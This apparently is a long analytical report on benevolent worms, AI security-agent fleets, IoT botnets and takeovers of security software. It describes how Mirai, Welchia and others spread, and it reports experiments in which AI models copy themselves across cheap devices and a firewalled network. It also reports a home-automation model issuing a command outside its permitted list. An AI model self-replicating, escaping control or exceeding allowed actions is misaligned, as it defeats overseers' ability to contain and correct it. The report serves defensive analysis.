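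Their best answer is that attacking agents would discover unknown weaknesses. Patch management delivers fixes for flaws that someone has already found, and it does not detect a password left in a file. But an agent confined to its own device could find that password and report it without being able to use it. Central agents could then test whether it gives access to anything important. This arrangement would miss some routes that only an attacker on a particular laptop could find, but it would probably catch many of the common mistakes. A lack of discovery may not be the main problem anyway, because defenders already have a long backlog of known flaws to fix. Attacking agents would mostly add to that backlog unless they also made repairs faster.

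Weaver and Ellis admit that patch management cannot reliably rescue a machine after malware has taken it over, because malware often disables the defences it finds. They see this as a problem for any method of recovery, including good worms.

Government advice now supports narrower agents. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the guidance as recommending that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk tasks. Followed strictly, this advice would rule out most AI-driven security agents as well as those that carry out attacks, because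 even a confined agent usually needs administrator rights.

Matsuoka reaches a less restrictive conclusion by applying his conditions to four designs. A chat program without tools cannot delete anything by itself. An agent in an isolated workspace can wreck only that workspace. A networked fleet with shared memory, broad powers and common credentials leaves all three routes open. A hardened fleet, with separate checks on what agents may do and backups they cannot alter, blocks each route in at least two places. He derived this comparison by reasoning and did not test it on real fleets, but it suggests that there are options other than using attacking agents or having no agents at all.

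### The same channel in a hijacker's hands

The features that let patches spread faster than a worm would work equally well for an attacker who took over the patch server. The attacker would not need to find targets or break into them, because the server would have a list of every machine and a connection to each, and the daemons would install whatever it sent. The attacker would gain the complete coverage that Weaver and Ellis promise the defender. The two assume that the administrator stays in control and do not discuss such a takeover.

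Removing the agents' attack tools would do little to stop an intruder who controls the central management system, because anyone who can install software on every machine can also install attack tools. Limiting an agent's powers helps more when an intruder hijacks only that agent, or when the agent misbehaves on its own. Supporters of central management therefore need a separate argument that the central system is safe enough.

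In favour of central management, Weaver and Ellis note that using patch management for defence creates no new central target, because any well-run organisation already requires it for ordinary software. Putting AI agents behind it may, however, give attackers new ways in. A company can also concentrate its best people and strictest checks on a few servers, which it could not do for ten thousand laptops. Schneier made a similar case for uniform systems, citing Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard it.

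The defender may also be able to release updates more slowly. Guan and colleagues' worm needed days to spread through a small and very vulnerable network. Against a worm that slow, a company could release each update over several hours, leaving time to halt a malicious one, and still finish well before the worm did. Faster worms would leave less time for this, and a company that always releases updates slowly gives hostile code longer to spread.

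### Questions that divide the three views

Supporters of attacking agents, critics who see them as an attack platform, and supporters of narrow agents under central management disagree on six questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Does defensive code stay under its owner's control? DARPA expected better engineering to achieve this for agents that enter other people's networks. Weaver and Ellis thought that nobody could put a limit on the damage from a good worm.
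2. Who ends up holding the devices when several parties can get into them? The white-blood-cell idea depends on defenders keeping the machines they reach. If criminals usually take them back, the defenders' effort may gain little.
3. How often do attackers take over security and management software? Frequent takeovers would strengthen the attack-platform argument and also damage the case for central management. If they are rare, the benefits of a fleet count for more.
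4. Can outsiders turn AI agents against their owners, and do agents sometimes turn without them? If both are rare, an AI-driven fleet is not much more dangerous than ordinary management software.
5. How fast would a takeover spread? People can intervene in one that lasts for days, but a single order through a control channel might leave them no time.
6. Do restrictions hold when an intruder or a capable agent works against them? Supporters of narrow agents rely on this most heavily, but anyone who wants attacking agents to stay within their assigned targets relies on it too.

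## What happened when good worms were released

The record of self-spreading programs with helpful aims begins around 1980 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where two researchers ran worms on their colleagues' computers with their cooperation. The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and at night many of them only tested their own memory. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how the two researchers used these idle machines.

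Each worm consisted of several segments, which ran on separate machines and communicated with one another. If a segment stopped communicating, the others looked for an idle machine to run a replacement. The segments could not break into machines. A segment sent a query to check whether a machine was idle and, if it was, sent a request for it to restart and load the worm's program over the network. Users could take their computers back at any time by restarting them. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code needed to write to a disk, so that they could assure users their files were safe.

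One night they left a small worm running as a test, and by the next morning dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever somebody restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines. Because the damaged copy crashed every new host, the worm never reached its full size and kept looking for more machines. Some of the computers that might still have been running it were in locked rooms. They had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every copy quit, and it worked. But 100 crashed machines remained around the building, and nobody could restart them over the network.

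Ordinary network faults could also make a worm grow. If a break in the cable separated the two segments of a worm, each treated the other as dead and started a replacement, leaving two worms when the connection came back. Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and made a segment shut itself down if it kept missing reports from the others. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After this early period, the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them, in one case for over a month.

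Later writers have made the episode sound worse than it was. According to Shoch and Hupp's paper, the worm that failed was only exercising its control mechanism, and their worms ran useful jobs, including a test of network hardware on as many as 120 machines. Lemos (2005), in *Benign Worms*, wrote that the researchers were using the worm to update network drivers and crashed every computer they had. The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev wrote in 1994 that runaway worms forced them to give up the experiments. The paper supports neither account. The Xerox case shows that skilled people can control a worm on machines that cooperate with it, though Shoch and Hupp did so only after a failure they did not fully understand.

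### Worms that entered without permission

Other people wrote worms to fight worms. In the early 1970s a program called Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and one version copied itself. Shoch and Hupp mention a second program, Reaper, which moved through the network to find copies of Creeper and log them out. In 2001 the Cheese worm tried to repair Linux machines infected by a hostile worm, Li0n (Fisher, 2003, *Security Experts Decry Good Worm*). Somebody also wrote Code Green to counter Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers, but Weaver and Ellis list Code Green as written rather than released.

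In April 2003 the technology columnist Rapoza (2003), in *Up With Good Worms*, proposed that trusted security bodies build good worms. He opposed worms like Cheese that "come out of nowhere". A good worm could carry an expiry date and a limit on the network capacity it used. He argued that worms got out of control only because nobody had yet designed a legitimate one and let other experts review it. There would be time for a review because most hostile worms used flaws that had been public for months. Four months later an anonymous author released a worm that had an expiry date but no effective limit on its traffic.

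### Welchia

Microsoft disclosed a serious flaw in Windows on 16 July 2003. Blaster, a hostile worm, began spreading through it 26 days later, and Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed a week after that. *The Welchia Worm* (Bransfield, 2003) suggests that Welchia's author may have got the idea from the security mailing list Bugtraq, where administrators were complaining about unpatched machines and one asked whether somebody could turn Blaster into a worm that patched them. One of the first replies warned that this would break several laws.

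Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, describes how the worm used two flaws for which Microsoft had already issued patches. One, which Blaster also used, was in the part of Windows that lets a program on one computer call on a program on another. Attackers could reach the other through Microsoft's web server software. Both were buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites other parts of memory. By carefully choosing the excess data, an attacker can make the machine run their own instructions.

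Once on a machine, Welchia set itself up to run at every start, stopped any program called "msblast" and deleted Blaster's file. If the machine lacked the patch for the flaw that Blaster used, Welchia downloaded it from Microsoft, installed it and restarted the computer. If the year was 2004, Welchia removed itself. Otherwise, it began looking for more machines.

These repairs were incomplete and sometimes faulty. Griffith found that Welchia removed only the original Blaster, not its variants. It fetched the patch only for English and a few East Asian languages, so a computer set up in German would have received the worm without the patch. It did not fix the web server flaw, even on machines it had entered through it. Bransfield adds, citing Microsoft, that the worm sometimes misidentified the updates a machine already had and installed the patch incorrectly. Such a machine stayed vulnerable,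 and later attempts to install the patch properly might fail.

The worm's expiry date was a useful but imperfect safeguard. Administrators could make the worm expire early by setting a computer's clock to 2004 and restarting. But it expired only if the year was exactly 2004, so a machine that first ran the worm in 2005 would have kept it.

### Why Welchia did more harm than Blaster

Most of the trouble came from the way Welchia searched for new machines. Before attacking an address, it sent a ping, a short message in the ICMP protocol, to check whether a computer was there. One of its methods was to ping every address in its own block of 65,536, in order and at high speed. If the worm infected 100 machines in one company, each would scan the same block, and together they would send more than 6.5 million pings in a single pass.

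Blaster searched slowly and used ordinary connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic and slows down when a network is congested. Welchia's pings did not slow down when the network was congested. Weaver and Ellis conclude that Welchia was far more disruptive than Blaster, the worm it was removing.

The best-known victim was the US Navy Marine Corps Intranet. Weaver wrote in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (21 August 2003) that Welchia had reportedly made three quarters of the network unusable. He took that figure from a news article, so it is only a rough one. Three years later, Weaver and Ellis still named Welchia, not Blaster, as the cause.

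Bransfield describes a smaller outbreak at an unnamed government organisation, where he worked in the network operations centre. About 20 people there shared a firewall with an office of about 1,000 users. The firewall blocked the routes that Blaster used, but a senior engineer came back from a business trip with Welchia on his laptop and plugged it in behind the firewall. That evening, traffic from this one laptop overloaded the firewall. Bransfield disconnected the laptop around midnight. Judging by the logs, apparently no other machine had the worm.

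By the next morning at least two more machines were infected, and the team soon found another six. They tried to remove infected machines one by one, but the worm was spreading too quickly, so they shut down every workstation and file server in the operations centre, disconnected the 1,000-user office and repaired the machines from CDs. The harm in this account came from Welchia's traffic and the work of removing it, with no sign that it damaged any files.

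### Whether Welchia opened a backdoor

Weaver and Ellis deny that Welchia was benevolent. They write that it opened a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get back into a machine, and that the real purpose of its patching was to keep out competitors. They give no technical details. Bransfield also uses the word "backdoor", because an infected machine kept a network port open, usually port 707.

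According to Griffith's analysis, Welchia used the port to spread. When the worm broke into a new victim, it made the victim connect back to the attacking machine on that port, and the attacking machine then sent the commands for copying the worm across. Bransfield's own record of the network traffic also shows the victim contacting the attacker. Neither analysis shows a stranger using the port to control an infected machine.

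Welchia probably didn't install a backdoor in the usual sense, though it did leave each machine with a file-transfer service that required no password. The worm's expiry date also fits poorly with the motive Weaver and Ellis suggest, since someone who wanted to keep control of the machines would have had little reason to make the worm delete itself within five months.

### Racing a hostile worm

Welchia was written to clean up after a worm that was already widespread. A more ambitious plan is to release a good worm early enough to reach vulnerable machines before the hostile one does. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a way to make one quickly, by converting the hostile worm itself into an "anti-worm" that disinfects the machines the original has infected. They evaluated the method on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer. The anti-worms were effective in simulations, but the paper also discusses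 important limitations and the effect on the wider network.

Weaver and Ellis simulated the race between a hostile worm and a good one and got a much more discouraging result. They scattered 300,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses and let each infected machine try 200 addresses a second. They released the good worm, which spread equally fast, from a single machine after the hostile worm had infected a set share of the vulnerable machines. When that share was 0.01%, or 30 machines, the good worm saved fewer than 3% of the vulnerable machines in the median of 100 runs. When the share was 0.1% or more, the good worm made almost no difference.

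This is mostly because the two worms grow at the same percentage rate while each has infected few machines, so the ratio between them stays roughly where it began. If there are 30 hostile copies to one good one at the start, the good worm should reach about one machine in 31, or 3.2%.

With the same settings, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 72 seconds, so the number of infected machines doubles roughly every 50 seconds. The hostile worm reaches 30 machines in about four minutes. To detect it, prepare the good worm and release it in that time, a defender would realistically have to automate all three steps. But the best detection systems of the day raised slightly more than one false alarm a day, according to Weaver and Ellis, and an automatic defence might release a worm in response to each one.

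The simulation seems to assume that the good worm cannot retake a machine the hostile one already holds. Castaneda and colleagues designed theirs to do that, and if it worked reliably, a late start would matter much less. Weaver and Ellis reply that attackers usually close the hole they came in through, sometimes by accident. On Windows 2000, for example, Blaster's method of entry blocked further attacks through the same flaw. A good worm would then need another flaw, or a mistake in the hostile worm. It could also spread faster, for instance by starting with a list of vulnerable machines, but the attacker could prepare the same list.

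### Keeping a worm on its owner's network

A good worm might cause fewer problems if it never left its owner's network. Aitel (2006), a researcher at the security company Immunity, called such a program a nematode, after the small worms that gardeners use against pests. *Kill Pests, Dont Spread Them* (Seltzer, 2005) quotes his definition: "A controlled worm that can be used for beneficial purposes."

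Aitel's main safeguard was a permission server. Before attacking an address, the worm would query this server and proceed only if it confirmed that the address was on its list. The server would respond only for networks the owner was allowed to attack. A second check would test whether the target was running the owner's worm-management software.

A nematode would stop spreading if permission from the server failed to arrive, so an owner who noticed a problem could turn off the server. The Xerox worm, by contrast, kept running until a stop message reached it. However, anyone who took over the nematode's server, or learned to forge its answers, could send the worm to new targets. The worm could also crash a machine it had permission to enter, or flood the network from there. According to eWeek's *Nematodes*, Aitel acknowledged that worms are very hard to write, are hard to target and control,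 and use a lot of network capacity.

Weaver and Ellis preferred patch management here too. Lemos suggested a middle option, a central system that tries known attacks on the owner's machines and updates any it gets into. If it went wrong, the owner would have to shut down one machine rather than clean a whole network. He added that HP had experimented with a similar system. Lemos's proposal is close to the central agents that vendors such as Microsoft now sell, and it offers most of what Aitel wanted from a nematode.

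### Objections about control and consent

Many objections to good worms are older than Welchia. Members of an online forum about viruses told Bontchev why they disliked the idea, and his *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* sorts their reasons into twelve. The most important is loss of control. Someone who writes a self-spreading program cannot know which machines it will reach, so they cannot test it on all of them. It may even reach kinds of system that did not exist when they wrote it. If they later find a mistake, they have no reliable way to recall every copy.

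Expert review may not make worms as safe as Rapoza hoped. Reviewers can find mistakes in the code, but they can't examine machines that nobody knew the worm would reach. Welchia's patching was faulty even though the patch itself came from Microsoft, because the worm incorrectly assessed the machines it was patching.

Schneier's objection is mainly about consent. In *Benevolent Worms*, a 2008 blog post repeating an argument he made in 2003, he writes that good software distribution lets people choose what they want, adapts the installation to the machine, and makes it easy to stop or remove the software and to know what is installed where. A successful worm is small, runs without asking and keeps going until something stops it. Any change that makes a program a better worm makes it a worse way to distribute software, and vice versa. Several commenters complained that the Microsoft research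 he was attacking was about distributing data efficiently, but his argument doesn't depend on that example.

Rapoza answered the objection about consent by arguing that an owner who leaves a known hole open for months has given up responsibility for the machine, which becomes a danger to everyone else when others take it over. He compared such an owner to a traveller who knowingly spreads SARS, whom the authorities may quarantine. The comparison has some force for a machine that is already attacking others, but less for one that is only vulnerable. The same dispute arose again over Hajime and BrickerBot, which entered household devices without permission.

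Consent also has a practical use that Rapoza's argument leaves out, because the owner usually knows what the machine is for. Weaver and Ellis point out that a patch may require a restart, and restarting a critical machine can do more damage than the infection. Asking first does not fully solve this. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that has to run an urgent program for a patient while a virus designed to help delays it by asking permission. His solution was to let owners decide in advance. The program would enter a machine only if the administrator had published a digitally signed invitation, and only after proving its own identity with a signature.

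Bontchev's best example of useful self-copying code was a company's antivirus system. When a computer logged in to the network, the system checked its antivirus version, offered an update if necessary, and refused access if the user declined. This is essentially central software management and not much of a worm. Several antivirus companies already sold such products in 1994, but Bontchev noted that the products did not yet use cryptography to check that an update was genuine, so an attacker could misuse them.

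### Lessons for agents that owners install

Some objections to good worms do not apply to agents that owners install themselves. Installing them is not trespass, and the simulated race is irrelevant because they are already in place and do not have to spread from a single machine. If anything, the result supports installing defences before an attack begins.

Agents that attack other machines could cause the same traffic problem as Welchia if they were installed on every device. If 10,000 laptops each swept the same block of addresses as Welchia, they would send about 655 million pings, even though none of the agents had copied itself. The owner could avoid this by using a central server to divide the work among the agents, but would then depend more on that server. Agents that examine only their own device would not create this traffic.

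Coding mistakes are a risk in any fleet, whether or not the software copies itself. The Xerox researchers had their users' cooperation and still crashed 100 machines. Lemos describes a later case in which the antivirus company Trend Micro sent out a faulty update that made its customers' computers use all their processing power. The update did not copy itself, but the cleanup was similar to that after a worm. In both cases the same faulty program ran on many machines before anyone could intervene. An owner who controls the updates can at least test each one on a few machines first, which a worm's author usually cannot do.

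The Xerox safeguards would also suit a modern fleet of security agents, especially the worm watcher, because it ran separately from the program it monitored and could still act when that program failed. But stop commands need protection too. Bontchev warned that an attacker could send a "terminate" message to a program that a site relied on, and he recommended that programs accept such commands only with a valid signature. A forged stop command sent to the fleet would turn off the defences on every device at once.

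## What botnets of household devices show about who ends up in control

Forging commands is only one way to take control of a group of devices. Cameras, routers and TV boxes have often been taken over in other ways, because millions of them run similar software, stay online all day and rarely receive patches. Over the past decade or so, criminals, self-appointed protectors, a manufacturer and a state-linked group have all controlled large numbers of them, usually without the owners' knowledge. If the way in stayed open, control kept passing to whoever got in next, but once it closed, control stayed with whoever held the server address or secret key that the devices obeyed.

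### Mirai and its rivals

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, turned household devices into a botnet for flooding websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs seven months of its history from several kinds of measurement, including bait devices and records of unwanted traffic.

An infected device tried random internet addresses until it found one that accepted Telnet, an old way to log in to a machine and type commands. It then guessed usernames and passwords from a list of 62 pairs, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If a guess worked, the device reported the address and password to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai, so the malware could spread without a sophisticated exploit.

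Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, initially doubling roughly every 75 minutes. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, then peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after somebody added a second way to infect devices, using a flaw in the remote management of home routers. Its targets included the web host OVH and Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on to direct visitors to them, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

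Mirai's creators gave up sole control of it on 30 September 2016, when they published the source code and other people began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure. These versions competed for the same devices. After infecting a device, Mirai shut down the Telnet service it had come through and stopped any rival malware it recognised, including other copies of Mirai. But it ran only in the device's working memory, so a restart erased it and reopened Telnet with the same factory password. The first version to find the device after that could take control of it.

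One of these newcomers was Daniel Kaye, a British hacker whom an employee of one Liberian phone company had paid to attack another. In November 2016 his version tried and failed to take over home routers in Germany, but the attempt crashed them and cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Attackers competing for control can therefore damage devices even when none of them gains it.

Mirai's operators could also lose control of infected devices to one another. Each device connected to an address built into its copy of the program and did not check a signature on the commands it received. Anyone who seized that address, or broke into the server behind it, would have gained control of every device that connected there.

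### Protectors who did not ask

Linux.Wifatch, which a researcher noticed on his own router in 2014, also entered devices through weak passwords. It removed other malware, turned off Telnet and left a message advising the owner to change the password and update the device. In October 2015, the security company Symantec estimated that Wifatch was on tens of thousands of devices and said it had not seen anyone use it for an attack.

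The group that wrote Wifatch called itself the White Team. It signed its commands with a private key, and each device used the matching public key to check that they were genuine. The devices passed commands to one another, so a rival had no central server to capture. When the White Team published the source code, it withheld the private key. It also conceded that its good intentions were no guarantee, since somebody might steal the key or, more likely, find a bug that let anyone in.

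Edwards and Profetis (2016) discovered the Hajime worm in October 2016. It spread through factory passwords, much as Mirai did, and then blocked several of the routes that Mirai used to infect devices. It occasionally displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems", meaning a hacker who breaks in for good ends.

Hajime's devices fetch their settings and updates from one another. They find the files through the public network of BitTorrent, a popular file-sharing system, by looking under labels that change daily, according to the security company Radware. Ordinary BitTorrent users depend on the same network, so nobody can simply shut it down. A rival could join the network and pass files along, but the files are signed, so the rival couldn't write a new one that the devices would accept.

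This open design also let outsiders measure the botnet. In a study presented in 2019, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues recorded Hajime's use of the BitTorrent network every 16 minutes for four months. They also contacted the infected devices directly and collected more than 10.5 million distinct keys that the devices used to identify themselves. The number of keys can exceed the number of devices, because a device that restarted and was reinfected could appear under a new key. They found that devices joined and left the botnet constantly, and that its author could enlarge it quickly by adding a new exploit.

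Counts for other botnets are usually rougher. *Analyzing the Propagation of IoT Botnets* points out, in comparing Hajime with Mirai, that growth estimates tend to rely on the traffic that reaches bait devices.

Researchers who took Hajime's program apart found code for spreading and updating but none for attacking websites. Radware describes Hajime as able to update itself and quickly add new functions to its devices, so its author could have added attack code to the whole botnet at any time with one signed file. Only the person with the signing key could do this, and nobody could identify that person or hold them to account. Welchia's author, by contrast, had no way to change copies already released.

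No outsider is publicly known to have redirected Wifatch or Hajime, which is moderately good evidence that signed commands work, even on cheap devices whose owners do nothing to help. The evidence would be stronger if anybody knew how many rivals had tried. The signatures protected only the command channel, so a restart could still remove Hajime and leave the device open to Mirai again.

BrickerBot's author gave up on protecting household devices and destroyed them instead. In March 2017, researchers running a bait device counted 1,895 attacks by the program in four days. BrickerBot logged in with factory passwords, then corrupted the device's storage and cut its connection, often permanently. Its author, who called himself the Janitor, retired that December and claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices, a number nobody has confirmed.

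BrickerBot solved the problem of control only in the narrow sense that no rival could command the devices it wrecked. Their owners lost the use of their cameras or internet connections. Anybody could also use the same method. The Janitor published part of his code, and in 2019 a teenager released a similar program, Silex, which disabled a few thousand devices.

### A protective botnet with the owner's permission

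AntibIoTic, a design by the computer scientist Michele De Donno and colleagues, began as a response to Mirai. It would break into a device through the same weak passwords Mirai used, remove any malware, tell the owner about the problem and then try to secure the device. Unlike Hajime's author, its designers intended to work in the open and publish data about what the program found.

A later version runs with the owner's consent instead of breaking in. It moves much of the work to a gateway, a machine between the household's devices and the internet. The gateway inspects the devices and their traffic, and can protect some devices that are too weak to run security software themselves.

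Owners' consent makes the arrangement lawful, and with a gateway, not every device needs its own agent. The designers still have to keep intruders out of the gateway and the servers that direct it. AntibIoTic is still an academic design, so it has no history of attempted takeovers to compare with Hajime's. It also depends on owners signing up, and people who never changed a factory password may be slow to do so.

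### Malware removed through its own channel

Police have used a criminal control channel to protect infected computers. PlugX is malware that lets an outsider run commands on a Windows computer. One version, which the US government attributes to hackers paid by China, spread through USB drives. Every computer it infected reported to a single internet address, which the hackers seemed to have stopped using by 2023. The French security company Sekoia bought the address for $7 that September. Computers at 90,000 to 100,000 different internet addresses then contacted it each day.

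PlugX already included a command to delete itself. Sekoia and the French authorities worked out how to send it, and the FBI tested the method and obtained court warrants to use it in the United States. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from 4,258 American computers.

The infected computers had no way to detect that someone new controlled them. They ran the FBI's commands, as they had run the hackers', because the commands came from the right address. Another buyer could have paid $7 for that address and used it to steal files or install new malware, a danger Sekoia warned about. PlugX had no built-in limits on what the FBI could do, so the limits came from the courts. A signature check like Hajime's would have blocked commands from both thieves and the police.

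These were ordinary computers rather than household devices, but any fleet that treats an address as proof of identity can have the same weakness. The weakness can also remain after the owner loses interest in the fleet, for instance if a security vendor closes and lets its domains expire while its agents are still running.

### The largest botnets of 2026

Several recent botnets were made up of devices that came with malware. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google and other experts concluded the manufacturer, Videostrong, was responsible. The malware loaded the first time a customer turned on the box.

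Videostrong sold criminals access to its boxes and also installed their programs. Some of these programs were used for advertising fraud, and others let strangers disguise their location by using the household's internet connection, which is known as a residential proxy service. A single box could therefore be controlled by its maker while also running software for several of the maker's customers.

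Google took legal action against the domains and servers that Videostrong used to run the botnet. This is the usual way to stop a centrally controlled botnet, and it works without anyone having to visit the homes where the devices are. Google expected the action to cut the criminals off from at least 10 million more devices. Ben Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, thought even the figure of 1.3 million was "highly conservative".

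Kimwolf's operators got into home networks through residential proxy services run by other companies. These services send their customers' traffic through software on a device inside the home. A widespread flaw in the services let the operators reach other Android devices on the same network, which a router would normally shield from outsiders. Krebs reports that Kimwolf infected millions of TV boxes "virtually overnight". After Synthient published its research in January 2026, dozens of proxy companies fixed the flaw, and the botnet broke into much smaller pieces.

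Botnets can return after they are disrupted. *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a network known as BADBOX 2.0 hijacked 10 million TVs and used them to fake 5 billion advertising requests a week. In late November, *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that BADBOX had returned and was now faking 40 billion requests a day. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but the operators were clearly able to resume.

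States also want this access, and a small botnet can be enough for them. JDY, a botnet linked to the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon, had about 1,500 routers and other devices in June 2026, most of them in the United States. Its operators use them to search other people's systems for security flaws within hours of the flaws being disclosed (Constantin, 2026, *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*).

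### AI models on cheap devices

All of these botnets depend on people to write new exploits and give orders. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, who both work at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether an AI model could run on household devices and copy itself between them. If it could, the devices might have no outside commander, and police would have no server to seize.

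They first bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but the 15 together ran it at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often less than a word, so a 100-word answer would take more than five minutes.

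In a second test, a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, had to get another model working on unfamiliar hardware, and succeeded on eight of nine types. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the first generation of copies managed this kind of setup 45% of the time, but later generations, which could read notes left by earlier copies, reached up to 84%. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) adds that advice from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference.

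The third test came closest to a worm. Zhou and Freeman put eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. The model had to find the other machines, copy the files to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

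#### What the tests left out

Each imitation device had an open debugging port, a connection meant for developers, that required no login, so GLM-5.2 did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed smaller models on them from outside rather than spreading itself from one TV box to another. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

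Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, argued on X that the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the models, which had explicit instructions to spread. He is right that the full process has not been demonstrated. He also objected to the open port, but that objection is weaker because many cheap Android TV boxes ship with that port open, and Kimwolf spread by using it. The instructions to spread matter if the concern is a model deciding to escape, but much less if the concern is a criminal using one, since a criminal would willingly give the same instructions.

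Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. Even then, they expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. In Red Code, they estimate that preparing devices takes 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with the larger Gemma. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days and nobody intervened, one device would become two million in about two months.

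Defenders would have other advantages. Internet providers could notice the model's large files moving between devices that normally never communicate, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. A botnet the size of Kimwolf, with more than two million devices, would also have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices.

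Household botnets driven by their own AI are therefore not yet the main threat to a company. The worm that Guan and colleagues built, which also runs on an open-weight model, did break into its targets. It needed only a few machines with powerful processors, and office networks are more likely than homes to have those.

### How closely a managed fleet resembles these devices

Control of a company's laptops should be much more stable than control of TV boxes. The company knows which machines it has, can give each one its own credentials, and can reinstall one that behaves strangely, and strangers can't log in with a password printed in a manual. The constant turnover among Mirai's rivals is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a fleet of security agents, unless the owner was very careless.

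XCPE and PlugX are closer comparisons, because control in both depended on a single channel. A security vendor's customers, like a TV box maker's, have to accept updates without being able to inspect all of them. The security vendor has a reputation and contracts to protect, which an obscure TV box maker may not, and Videostrong planted its malware deliberately. But an honest vendor could still lose its servers or signing keys to an intruder, who would then have the access that Videostrong sold.

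The clearest lesson to carry over from Hajime is to sign commands. A company can improve on this, for example by requiring two people to approve each signature, so that one thief or one disloyal employee can't command the fleet. However, signatures don't stop an AI agent from accepting a genuine order and carrying it out badly. Saxton (2026) describes a small test of this in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. He put a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and told it to control only two lights and a heater. When he asked for a garage light that was not on the list, the model issued the command anyway. He concluded that a separate program has to check such commands against the list.

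The two kinds of network also meet in employees' homes. A well-managed work laptop may share a connection with a TV box that a criminal controls, and Kimwolf's operators showed that they could use one device in a home to reach others. If the laptop carried an attacking agent with permission to probe nearby machines, the agent would probably examine the box. An AI-driven agent would then read text from a device that an attacker already controlled.

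## How often security and management software has been taken over

Since 2020, attackers have taken over widely used security or management software about once a year, counting only well-known cases. Any one product is unlikely to be taken over in a given year, but an attacker who succeeds can usually reach thousands of organisations. Most attackers so far have harmed only a small share of the organisations they could reach. They got in by exploiting a flaw in the software itself, corrupting its updates, or capturing the console or credentials that control it.

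### Flaws in the security product itself

On the evening of 19 March 2004, a worm called Witty began to infect computers through their security software. According to *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004), it exploited a buffer overflow in several firewall and intrusion-detection products from Internet Security Systems (ISS). The flaw was in the code that examined network traffic for attacks, so a computer could be infected just by inspecting the worm's traffic. Computers without ISS software were immune.

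The security company eEye had announced the flaw only the day before, according to SDSC, the San Diego supercomputing centre that housed Shannon and Moore's research group, CAIDA. ISS customers had one day's warning, compared with 26 days before Blaster. Witty infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds and only 50 more in the next twenty. CAIDA concluded that the author had either prepared a list of vulnerable machines or started the worm from machines he already controlled. eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm* describes a later reconstruction that traced the outbreak to a single machine, which makes the list more likely. The worm reached more than 12,000 machines in just over an hour.

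CAIDA (2004) reported that the Witty worm deleted random sections of the hard drive until the machine stopped working, so most of its victims probably lost data. In *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, Mikko (2004) thought the estimate of 12,000 infected machines was too low because many stopped working before outsiders could notice them, and others sat behind a second firewall that hid their traffic.

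The small number of ISS customers limited the damage. Weaver, who worked on the reconstruction, told eWeek that Witty was better written than Slammer and could have spread around the world just as fast if it had attacked more common software. A similar flaw in a security agent that runs on tens of millions of machines would give an attacker many more targets.

### Poisoned updates

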